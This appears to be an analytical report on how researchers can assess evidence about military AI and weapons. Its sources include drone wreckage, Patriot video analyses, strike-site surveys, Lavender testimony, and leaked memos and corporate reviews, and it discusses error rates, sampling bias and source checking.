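The V2U's computer has another likely use, which is navigation. HUR thinks the drone compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain, because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. A drone that used its computer only for this, and left every target to an operator, might well carry the same Jetson. The module alone is therefore weak evidence that the V2U chose its own targets, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that the V2U lacked the computing power to recognise anything.

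A human operator could also have chosen the target, since the V2U's modem can be used to fly the drone by video. The Ukrainian phone company that issued the SIM card should have a record of the data sent, which might help show whether this happened. A modest video stream of one megabit per second adds up to 75 megabytes in ten minutes, far more than a drone would need to report its position. If a V2U sent almost nothing in its last ten minutes, an operator was probably not watching through that modem. Investigators would still have to rule out a second radio and a target programmed before launch.

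One attack shows how much conclusions about a weapon can depend on interpretation. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered V2U drones, reported that seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they formed a circle, apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, and dived. The drones had coloured wings, which he thought helped them identify one another. John Hardie of Long War Journal wrote that the attack could suggest poor recognition of civilians only if the targets were civilian and the drones had found them autonomously. Even then, Russia might have programmed the drones to attack civilian vehicles, because soldiers on both sides use them.

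The Zaporizhzhia drone is a stronger case because its recognition code is good evidence of a function that the V2U's published parts list only suggested. But the code may go unused, or may only follow a target that an operator has marked, so researchers still need a log or a settings file to support the rest of the Ukrainian account. Allen's scepticism was reasonable in 2022, when there was little evidence beyond advertising, and he acknowledged in his title that the situation could change. A researcher who cited him today as evidence that Russian drones lack AI would be ignoring the wreckage recovered in the four years since.

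### When the enemy does the examination

Almost all the published detail on these drones comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to emphasise it. American chips in Russian weapons strengthen its case for tighter export controls, and a frightening new drone strengthens its case for more air defence. Ukraine also has the wrecks, and its engineers know them well. Its statements about the drones' parts deserve more trust than its statements about how the drones behave, because outsiders can compare a photograph of a circuit board with the manufacturer's catalogue.

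Small discrepancies are worth following up. Hubina and Euromaidan Press call the V2U's minicomputer a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal calls the board an A603. A clear photograph of the label could settle which is right. The articles are essentially one source for the parts list, since they all repeat HUR's release. Beskrestnov adds his own observations, but he works closely with the Ukrainian military.

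Outside researchers can use a manufacturer's reply as a partial check. In 2025 a Ukrainian official reported a Jetson Orin module in another Russian drone, the MS001. Nvidia told Tyson, a technology journalist, that it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke export rules. The reply did not confirm the find, but it helps explain why tracing such a part often ends at a reseller, and why the part's presence doesn't prove that Nvidia knew where it was going.

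Ukraine could make its findings easier to trust by letting foreign laboratories examine the same wrecks and copy the memory themselves. The laboratories should also be able to choose from all the recovered weapons in storage. A drone that hits its target and explodes usually destroys its own electronics, so the best-preserved specimens tend to be those that were jammed, crashed or failed to detonate. Even an honest sample of wreckage will therefore overrepresent failures, so researchers can't calculate a weapon's error rate directly from it.

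## Estimating error rates from recorded engagements and strike sites

Recovered drones overrepresent failures, so researchers estimating an error rate need evidence that also includes successes. They can use recordings of engagements or visit strike sites.

Researchers first define an error as something they can observe. A bomb that destroys the intended house and kills a neighbour counts as an error if the term means killing a civilian, but not if it means missing the target. Next they list every event in a chosen place and period, or draw a sample by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes. They examine each event in the same way and keep unclear cases separate. Then they divide the number of errors by the number of events and calculate the uncertainty. Before comparing the result with the official figure, they check that both use the same definition and cover the same events.

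### The Patriot dispute of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American Patriot batteries, the air defence system behind the 2003 shootdowns, fired at about 44 of them. Television showed explosions in the night sky. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

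The official success rate then fell to 96% in March 1991, 69% in May and 59% in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed the dispute for the American Physical Society in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They worked out that the 59% figure meant 26 successes in 44 engagements. Of these successes, the Army believed Patriot had destroyed the warhead in 22 and had pushed it off course or weakened its explosion in the other four.

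The Army had poor data on how often Patriot interceptors destroyed warheads. Patriot crews did not routinely run recording devices, apparently because they feared the devices would cause malfunctions. The system's computer recorded a probable kill when an interceptor exploded at the expected time and place, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead.

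The Army also relied on searches for damage on the ground. *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1992) describes how one engineer surveyed the Saudi sites in 24 days. He covered about a third of the engagements and often arrived after people had filled in the craters. He counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage, although some units had never looked and many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea. Raytheon, which had an interest in the result, received $520,000 to help with the Army's analysis.

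*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the 11 engagements in which the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the Scud's warhead. It found strong evidence of this for four Scuds, or about 9% of all engagements. That evidence included Patriot fragments in wreckage and radar tracks of a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as computer data showing that an interceptor had come close.

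The 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people often quote it as Patriot's success rate. A warhead that Patriot destroyed over the sea might have left no evidence. The House committee blurred this distinction when it wrote that there was a strong case that Patriots had hit only 9% of warheads, but it added that the true figure could be higher.

### What television footage could measure

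Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first challenged the official figures with data on damage in Israel. He and his colleague George Lewis then collected news crews' tapes, unedited where possible. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes Patriots missing Scuds and, in a few cases, hitting them without destroying the warhead.

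Lewis and Postol estimated distances in the video by using the Scud's own movement as a scale. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and at high altitude a Scud flew at about two kilometres a second, so seen from the side it moved about 67 metres between frames. In the first frame that showed an interceptor exploding, they measured the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved per frame. If the gap was three frames' movement or more, they called the attempt a clear miss. If the fireball covered the Scud, they recorded an overlap and did not estimate the distance. No attempt fell between these two categories.

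The main objection was that the cameras were too slow. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at CSIS, told the House committee that video would nearly always make a clean interception look like a miss. An interceptor might explode just in front of a Scud, but by the next frame the Scud would have flown past the fireball. In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts added that cameras at Patriot tests took 120 to 250 frames a second, and that the news tapes might splice different engagements together. GAO judged the tapes unreliable on their advice, without doing its own technical review.

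Zimmerman was right that the cameras could not measure a near miss, but the method only had to identify large ones. The explosion must have happened after the previous frame, so the Scud can have moved by at most one frame's worth since then. If N is the measured gap in frames' movement,

true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × distance moved per frame

With N = 3, the interceptor exploded at least 133 metres from a fast, high Scud, but a Patriot had to come within five to ten metres to destroy a warhead. Viewing the path at an angle makes both the gap and the movement per frame look shorter by about the same factor, so it has little effect on N.

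Lewis and Postol found 24 clear misses and eight overlaps. They scored the overlaps by looking for damage on the ground, a flash where the Scud landed, or an object that left the fireball on the same path. They scored another 12 Scuds from tapes that did not show the interception itself. Of 29 engagements, they counted 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The remaining Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

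The 29 engagements were not a random sample, because reporters filmed from wherever they were staying, often a hotel roof. The simplest way to deal with this is to assume that Patriot succeeded in every engagement without a scored failure. That gives an upper limit on its success rate:

| Evidence of failure accepted | Failures | Highest possible success rate in 44 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage on the ground | 8 | 82% |
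| Ground damage, or only clear misses on tape | 14 | 68% |
| Either of these, or a flash on the ground | 23 | 48% |
| All of Lewis and Postol's scores | 28 | 36% |

One or two tapes may show the same engagement twice, which would raise these limits by up to five percentage points.

The critics Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, accepted the first row, agreeing that heavy ground damage meant failure. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, so the manufacturer's engineers had conceded enough to rule out the 96% figure. But the three critics argued that Lewis and Postol's rules made it almost impossible for Patriot to score a success. They said a few fragments might disable a warhead without changing its path, and the heavy incoming missile could still make a flash when it hit the ground.

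Whether the Army's 59% could be right therefore depends mainly on the flashes. Sullivan and colleagues thought they came from exploding warheads, because the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads it had recovered nearly intact, so there could have been more duds. The panel had reviewed the method in detail but had not reanalysed the tapes. One of its six members doubted that the bright object in the tapes was always the warhead.

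By the end of the dispute, both sides had evidence that the wartime claims were false, and GAO had shown that the Army's records could not support its later claims. Patriot probably destroyed few warheads, but nobody has established how many. The American Physical Society offered to combine the tapes with the Army's classified data, but the Pentagon replied in May 1994 that another review would add little.

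### The 103 strikes in Nineveh

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, measured civilian deaths in the American-led air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes, or one in 157. The two journalists chose three areas of Nineveh province that ISIS had recently lost, which were the centres of Shura and Qaiyara and the crowded Aden district of eastern Mosul. They tried to visit the site of every airstrike that hit these areas while ISIS controlled them.

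The investigators marked the destruction on satellite images, then went from house to house. They left out buildings that ground fighting had damaged or that residents had demolished in revenge. At the other sites they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, such as weapons and ISIS literature. They also checked every reported civilian death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

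Of the 103 strikes they found, about one in five had killed civilians. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two journalists, puts the deaths at 75. The usual approximate formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of strikes. With p = 0.2 and n = 103, it gives 12% to 28%. A more accurate formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives 13% to 28% if 20 strikes were deadly. At the coalition's rate of one in 157, the journalists would have expected to find fewer than one deadly strike.

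Some of the bombs came from the Iraqi air force, so coalition analysts compared the 103 locations with their own strike log. They classed 30 as probable coalition strikes because the log showed a strike within 50 metres. Six of those 30 had killed at least 21 civilians in total. The rate is again one in five, with a wider interval of roughly 10% to 37%. The coalition had acknowledged none of these deaths. This is better evidence of undercounting than the contrast between one in five and one in 157, because both counts cover the same strikes.

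The log was incomplete too. The nearest strike it listed was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. In another case, a spokesman said the log recorded only one of several strikes within an hour. A researcher who relied on the log to decide which deaths the coalition had caused would have missed some.

### How far the Nineveh rate applies

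The 95% interval of 13% to 28% allows for chance, but not for the way Khan and Gopal chose the areas. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes (33%) had killed civilians, which leaves seven or eight of the 63 strikes (about 12%) in Shura and Aden. Because the rates differ so much between areas, the rate in a fourth town could easily fall outside the interval.

The journalists gave reasons to think the sample understated the national rate. The sample left out western Mosul, where deaths may have been highest, and all strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call them in. Most of Shura's civilians had fled before the heaviest bombing. Gopal also thought the coalition's long relationship with the Jibburi tribe gave it better informants in Nineveh than in Anbar province.

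However, all three areas were built up. The 14,000 strikes presumably included many on roads and fighting positions with few civilians nearby, so one in five is probably too high for the whole country. But the official rate would still be too low even if only a tenth of the strikes had been in places like these and the rest had killed no civilians. In that case, about 280 strikes would have killed civilians, three times the coalition's number.

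### What the casualty files added

In about half the deadly strikes in their sample, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. In one case an informant had seen a mortar under some trees on the edge of Qaiyara and passed on the coordinates. By the time the coalition bombed the area, ISIS had moved the mortar. The strike killed five members of a family.

The military later released to Khan its casualty assessments for strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, according to The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in these records. In July 2016, for example, American special forces bombed what they thought were three ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar. They reported killing 85 fighters but had hit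 houses, according to the article's text on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

The Pentagon attributed only 4% of the cases in its records to mistaken identity, according to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders*. When the Times visited strike sites, it attributed nearly a third of civilian deaths to mistaken identity. The figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of cases and the other a share of deaths, and a few strikes on crowded houses could account for many deaths. Still, the site visits suggest that investigators who stay at headquarters can miss why a strike went wrong, as well as the deaths it caused.

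Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from the files alone, because the files cover only strikes that prompted a report of civilian harm. They would also need data on strikes that prompted no report, and would have to visit some of those strike sites, as Khan and Gopal did.

### Why it is hard to blame the AI

All 103 strikes in the survey took place before the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, so a high rate of civilian deaths is not by itself evidence that AI was involved. If journalists found that one in five strikes also killed civilians in a later campaign that used Maven, they could not tell whether the software had raised the rate, lowered it or had no effect.

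In September 2015, the coalition bombed the Razzo family's two houses in Mosul, killing four people. It had filmed the houses with drones and concluded that they were an ISIS headquarters. The footage showed no women or children, but Khan pointed out that many women rarely left home under ISIS. The damage would have looked the same if recognition software had labelled the houses, so researchers could not tell from the rubble whether a person or software had made the mistake.

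An AI-assisted strike can go wrong at several points. The sensor may produce a blurred image, or the database may hold an old address. The model may mislabel a truck, the operator may accept the label without checking, and the commander may order the strike despite a warning. More than one of these failures may contribute to the same death. In the Qaiyara case, a perfect recognition model could have correctly identified the mortar when it was photographed and still have led the coalition to bomb the wrong place a day later.

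To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare strikes that used the system with similar strikes that did not. Otherwise they may mistake a difference in targets for an effect of the software. Suppose 5% of strikes in open country and 25% of strikes in towns kill civilians, whether or not anyone uses AI. If 80% of the AI-assisted strikes are in open country and 80% of the others are in towns, 9% of the AI-assisted strikes and 21% of the others will kill civilians. The software will seem to have cut the rate by more than half, even though it had no effect.

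The comparison would also need about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 3,200 of each to detect a fall from 10% to 8%. Khan and Gopal's whole investigation took 18 months.

Researchers should report the number of deadly strikes as well as the rate, because AI may let a force attack more often. If a headquarters cuts its rate from 20% to 10% but makes 300 strikes instead of 100, deadly strikes rise from 20 to 30.

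Researchers could make a fairer comparison if some units received the software earlier than others. They could see whether civilian harm changed in each group after the software arrived, but they would have to check what else changed at the same time. In Mosul, Gopal saw casualties rise sharply after the rule change of December 2016, but the pace of the fighting and the number of strikes were changing too.

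To estimate error rates, researchers would need to know each strike's time and place, the type of target, the weapon used, and whether the strike was planned or urgent. They would also need to know whether the system proposed the target, which version of the system was used, what the operator saw, and how long the review took. Investigators on the ground should establish the results of each strike. Strike records would still omit the targets that the system proposed and people refused, which researchers need in order to judge human control.

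### Airwars and the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Airwars normally studies civilian harm remotely. Its researchers gather local news, social media posts, accounts from other organisations and military statements, then grade each allegation by the strength of the evidence. By October 2017 they estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, about six times the official total. This method can cover a whole war, but it misses deaths that no one reports publicly. In downtown Qaiyara, where the survey found 13 deadly strikes, Khan recalled that at least two were definitely in Airwars' records. If there were few others, Airwars had missed most of the 13.

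In March 2026 Airwars and The Independent tried to establish whether AI had contributed to the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). He died on the night of 2 February 2024, when US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

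A Central Command spokesperson first told the journalists there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first. Moore's account is good evidence that the military used Maven in that night's operation, but weaker evidence that Maven picked out this target.

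Even if Maven was used in the strike, the software may not have made the mistake. Al-Rawi's brother said that the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. Maven could have identified the car correctly, and someone could then have failed to notice a man standing nearby. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as those of western Iraq, but it does not say how many trials this figure is based on. Researchers also cannot tell from the figure whether the software was wrong about this car.

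The spokesperson may not have had access to the relevant records. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US casualty assessments, including the files released to The New York Times, and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Neither outsiders nor the military can therefore use these assessments to count mistakes involving AI. Airwars' Somalia study found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, but for the same reason, this does not prove that AI had no effect. The error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants, came from insiders, not a survey of strikes.

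The Pentagon could start to fill this gap with little extra work. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If commanders copied that label into the strike log, and casualty investigators copied it into their assessments, the military could at least count how many of its acknowledged mistakes began with a labeled product.

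## Testimony, leaked documents and how to check them

Until armed forces record which targets began with an AI product, outsiders depend heavily on testimony from people who used the software. Contracts and directives don't show whether an officer opened the imagery, knew why the system had chosen a target, or feared a reprimand for refusing one, and the logs that might show some of this are secret. An officer who used the system can describe these things, and a leaked document can show what officials told one another when they didn't expect the public to read it.

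Insiders can also be mistaken, dishonest or out of date. Readers usually cannot question them, so the reliability of their evidence depends on how well the interviewer checked it.

### Checking an account

The interviewer first establishes what the person did or saw. An officer who approved targets can say how long he spent on each, but he may know the system's error rate only because a superior mentioned it at a briefing. The interviewer should ask for the unit, the dates, what the screen displayed, and what happened when someone refused a target. Questions should be open. "How did you check a target?" is better than "Did you have only 20 seconds?", which suggests the answer. The interviewer labels each statement as observation, hearsay or opinion, and keeps the distinction in the published text.

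The next step is to find people who don't know the first source, preferably from other units. They may still have read the same news article as the first source, so their evidence is most valuable when it covers unpublished details.

The interviewer also asks for documents, such as orders, slides or duty rosters. Even a roster can confirm that the source was there. To authenticate a document, the interviewer checks its date, format and signatures, and shows it to someone else who would have seen the original. In March 2003, UN inspectors found that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, partly because one carried the signature of a minister who had left office in 1989. A genuine document can still mislead if it is a draft or if officials have since fixed the problem it describes.

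Before publishing, the interviewer puts each specific claim to the institution and compares the reply with the claim word by word, because the institution may deny something slightly different from what was claimed.

Asking an institution to confirm that a leaked document is genuine can endanger the source. In 2017 The Intercept showed US officials a copy of a secret report to check that it was authentic. Creases suggested that someone had printed it, and investigators found that only six people had. One of them, Reality Winner, was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Describing a document's contents is safer than handing over a copy. Personal details can also identify a source. Suppose 300 soldiers work at a targeting centre, half are reservists, half of the reservists arrived in the first week, and a fifth of those speak Arabic. An article that mentions all three facts about its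 source narrows the suspects to 15.

### Lavender

Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Yuval Abraham (2024) made it public that April in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets.

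The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target entered his family's home, where the air force often bombed him at night. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold.

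About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army told them to accept Lavender's choices without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, for instance from his voice. B. said he had "zero added value as a human", spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day.

The 20-second check was only part of the review, which also included a separate estimate of civilian deaths. The workload does not seem to explain why the check was so short. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so B. could probably have spent longer on each if his instructions had required it.

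The officers' accounts are more credible because they incriminate the speakers, and because some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he also had a motive to speak. He told +972 Magazine he thought the bombing policy would endanger Israelis in the long run.

The military rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces in full. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

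The statement about directives and the officers' accounts could both be true, because the officers described what people did. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, the head of the military's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. In July 2025 the military told The National, for *Data-driven deaths* (2025), that Lavender "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". Making recommendations goes beyond what a simple database does, although the officer still makes the decision.

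### What "90% accurate" would mean

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved Lavender for general use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 wrong marks. Other problems could matter more:

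- **The definition.** The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If they counted such people as correct, and one in ten of the "correct" marks was of this kind, the number of people who were not fighters rises from 3,700 to about 7,000.
- **The threshold.** A lower threshold adds weaker cases. If the system marked 20,000 people with 10% errors, and officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more with 30% errors, 7,100 marks would be wrong.
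- **The evidence.** If the staff relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.
- **The wrong man.** B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the air force then bombed. A check of the original owner's affiliation would not detect this.

The figure is also easy to misread as the share of all Gazans whom Lavender classified correctly. Suppose Gaza had 30,000 militants and 2.27 million other people, and the system classified 90% of each group correctly. It would mark 27,000 militants and 227,000 other people, so only about 11% of the people it marked would be militants. A sample drawn only from marked people can estimate that percentage directly, but it cannot show how many militants the system missed.

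The 3,700 is not a death toll, because the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on one man at home could kill his whole family. Nobody has published what researchers would need to use the 90% figure: the sample, the threshold at the time, the definition of a correct mark and the evidence the checkers saw.

### What later reporting confirmed

Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with The Guardian, so the two outlets' first reports on Lavender rest on the same interviews. Larger investigations appeared that December. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers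 who knew their contents. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the AI systems.

| Claim in April 2024 | Officers behind it | Evidence from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people | Several | Three people described the scores to the Post; 16 described Lavender to the Times as a database |
| It marked some 37,000 | Four | Neither investigation confirmed the number |
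| A check took 20 seconds | One, about his own work | The Post reported reviews of three minutes to five hours, and times when staff confirmed only that the target was male |
| Some officers did no other check | Several | Three officers told the Times that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough |
| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two | The Times found an order of 7 October 2023 that allowed up to 20 |

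The rule on civilian deaths has the best support because it rests on an order as well as testimony. The evidence on human control also became stronger, but more complicated. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied by unit, and some said they confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

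These investigations may not be fully independent of the first. B. could be one of the anonymous officers in the later articles, and the newspapers could not compare names without breaking their promises to sources. But the Times interviewed far more people than +972 did, so the same six people are unlikely to be the source of all its reporting. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) had already compared the two sides' statements and found them partly consistent.

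There is now strong evidence that the Israeli military used Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that some units barely checked its output. Outsiders don't know how many units did this, how many people died as a result, or what Lavender's error rate was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

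### The US Army's network memo

A leaked document doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it describes the system only as it was on a particular day. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, signed a memo on Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others for $100 million. Mark Pomerleau revealed the memo in Breaking Defense, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, and Reuters followed with *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (2025).

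Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain access to it. Mike Stone of Reuters quotes the most important passage: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. The complaint about users matters for human control as well as for security, because investigators cannot check what users did before a strike if the network keeps no record of their actions.

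The Army didn't dispute that the memo was genuine. According to an updated version of Stone's article, it said it had already mitigated the problems and that only one application still had vulnerabilities. An early version said Anduril and Palantir had not commented, but a later one, Stone (2025), includes Anduril's reply that the memo described an outdated state of the programme. A researcher who saved only the first version would wrongly conclude that Anduril had not responded.

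Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the network's common data layer, the first major contract after the prototype. By the time of a large experiment in California in July, Army leaders were calling the network "ready to scale" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). Officials told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that security teams keep scanning afterwards (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

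These statements make it plausible that the Army fixed much of what Chiulli found, but all of them come from the Army. Code scans address the complaint about unverified software, but they don't show whether the network now records users' actions. An outsider could ask for evidence that it does. The memo is still good evidence that the prototype had serious faults in September 2025, but it doesn't establish whether the network troops use now has the same faults.

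### The Navy's drone boats

In August 2025 Reuters published an account of failed tests of the US Navy's uncrewed boats, citing videos and a dozen people familiar with the programme. In a test off California the previous month, a boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

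The video is evidence of the collision that doesn't depend on any of the dozen people, but it doesn't show the cause. Reuters's account of the cause comes from a person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies providing that software. The pause suggests that officials took the problem seriously, but it doesn't prove that L3Harris caused it.

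Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from two accidents, because the public doesn't know how many runs the Navy made. Tests are also where failures should happen. A researcher could use the report to ask the Navy for its test log and the results of the same manoeuvre after the fix.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Insiders can also tell a supplier what its customer is doing. In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, reviewed documents and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Because the review could not cover those servers, it was weak evidence that no such use had occurred.

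On 6 August The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to Al Jazeera's *Microsoft cloud used in Israeli mass surveillance of Palestinians*. AURDIP's copy of the Guardian article, *‘A million calls an hour’*, describes a meeting in late 2021 at which the unit's commander won the support of Microsoft's chief executive for moving secret material into the cloud.

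Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had cut off those services. It found the evidence in its own financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening any of the military's files. Many of those records probably existed in May, but the company was then looking for harm to people in Gaza, and the journalists had since given it a much more specific allegation to check. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources knew things Microsoft could not see for itself.

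A company seldom admits such a thing about a large customer without good evidence, so this is among the strongest confirmations leak-based reporting on military technology has received. But the admission is narrow. Smith did not confirm mass surveillance, although SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* reports that the review "confirmed" it. He also did not confirm that the Israeli military had used the stored calls to choose targets for airstrikes.

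The effect on the military's work is uncertain too. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the military responded. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes the departure directly to the findings of an internal review. The Decoder (2026) reports that Microsoft has also tightened its rules for conflict zones.

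### Testimony to legislatures

Legislators can question officials and executives in public, sometimes under oath. Witnesses at many US congressional hearings don't take an oath, but knowingly misleading a committee can still be a crime. Instead of relying on news summaries, researchers should read the transcript and the written answers that witnesses submit later, which are often more precise.

The threat of punishment does not guarantee accurate testimony. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting their phone records in bulk. Clapper apologised for an erroneous answer, and nobody prosecuted him.

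Most misleading testimony is subtle. Witnesses may answer a narrower question than the one asked, offer to continue in a closed session, or give a number that nobody present can check, such as Palantir's 2024 figure for Maven's users. Testimony is most useful when legislators already hold a document. A specific question such as "How many operators rejected a target last month?" is also much harder to evade than "Are humans in control?"

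Court declarations can be better evidence because an opponent may challenge them, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### How insider evidence fails

Honest insiders may see only a small part of the system. Former senior Israeli officials told the Post that the intelligence reports commanders received did not specify whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. A general could therefore testify sincerely that analysts had chosen a target when software had proposed it. Victims and witnesses see the effects of a strike but may not know how the target was chosen. The National describes a strike that killed members of the Obeid family and writes that AI had "almost certainly" flagged two men who had entered the building. A neighbour saw the men go in, but nobody outside the military could see what had led to the strike.

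A source's knowledge also goes out of date. An autumn 2024 essay in the London Review of Books draws on interviews with Israeli intelligence veterans, some of whom had left the military a decade earlier. These early leavers could describe its culture of surveillance but not its use of Lavender, which, according to the Post, the military developed in 2020.

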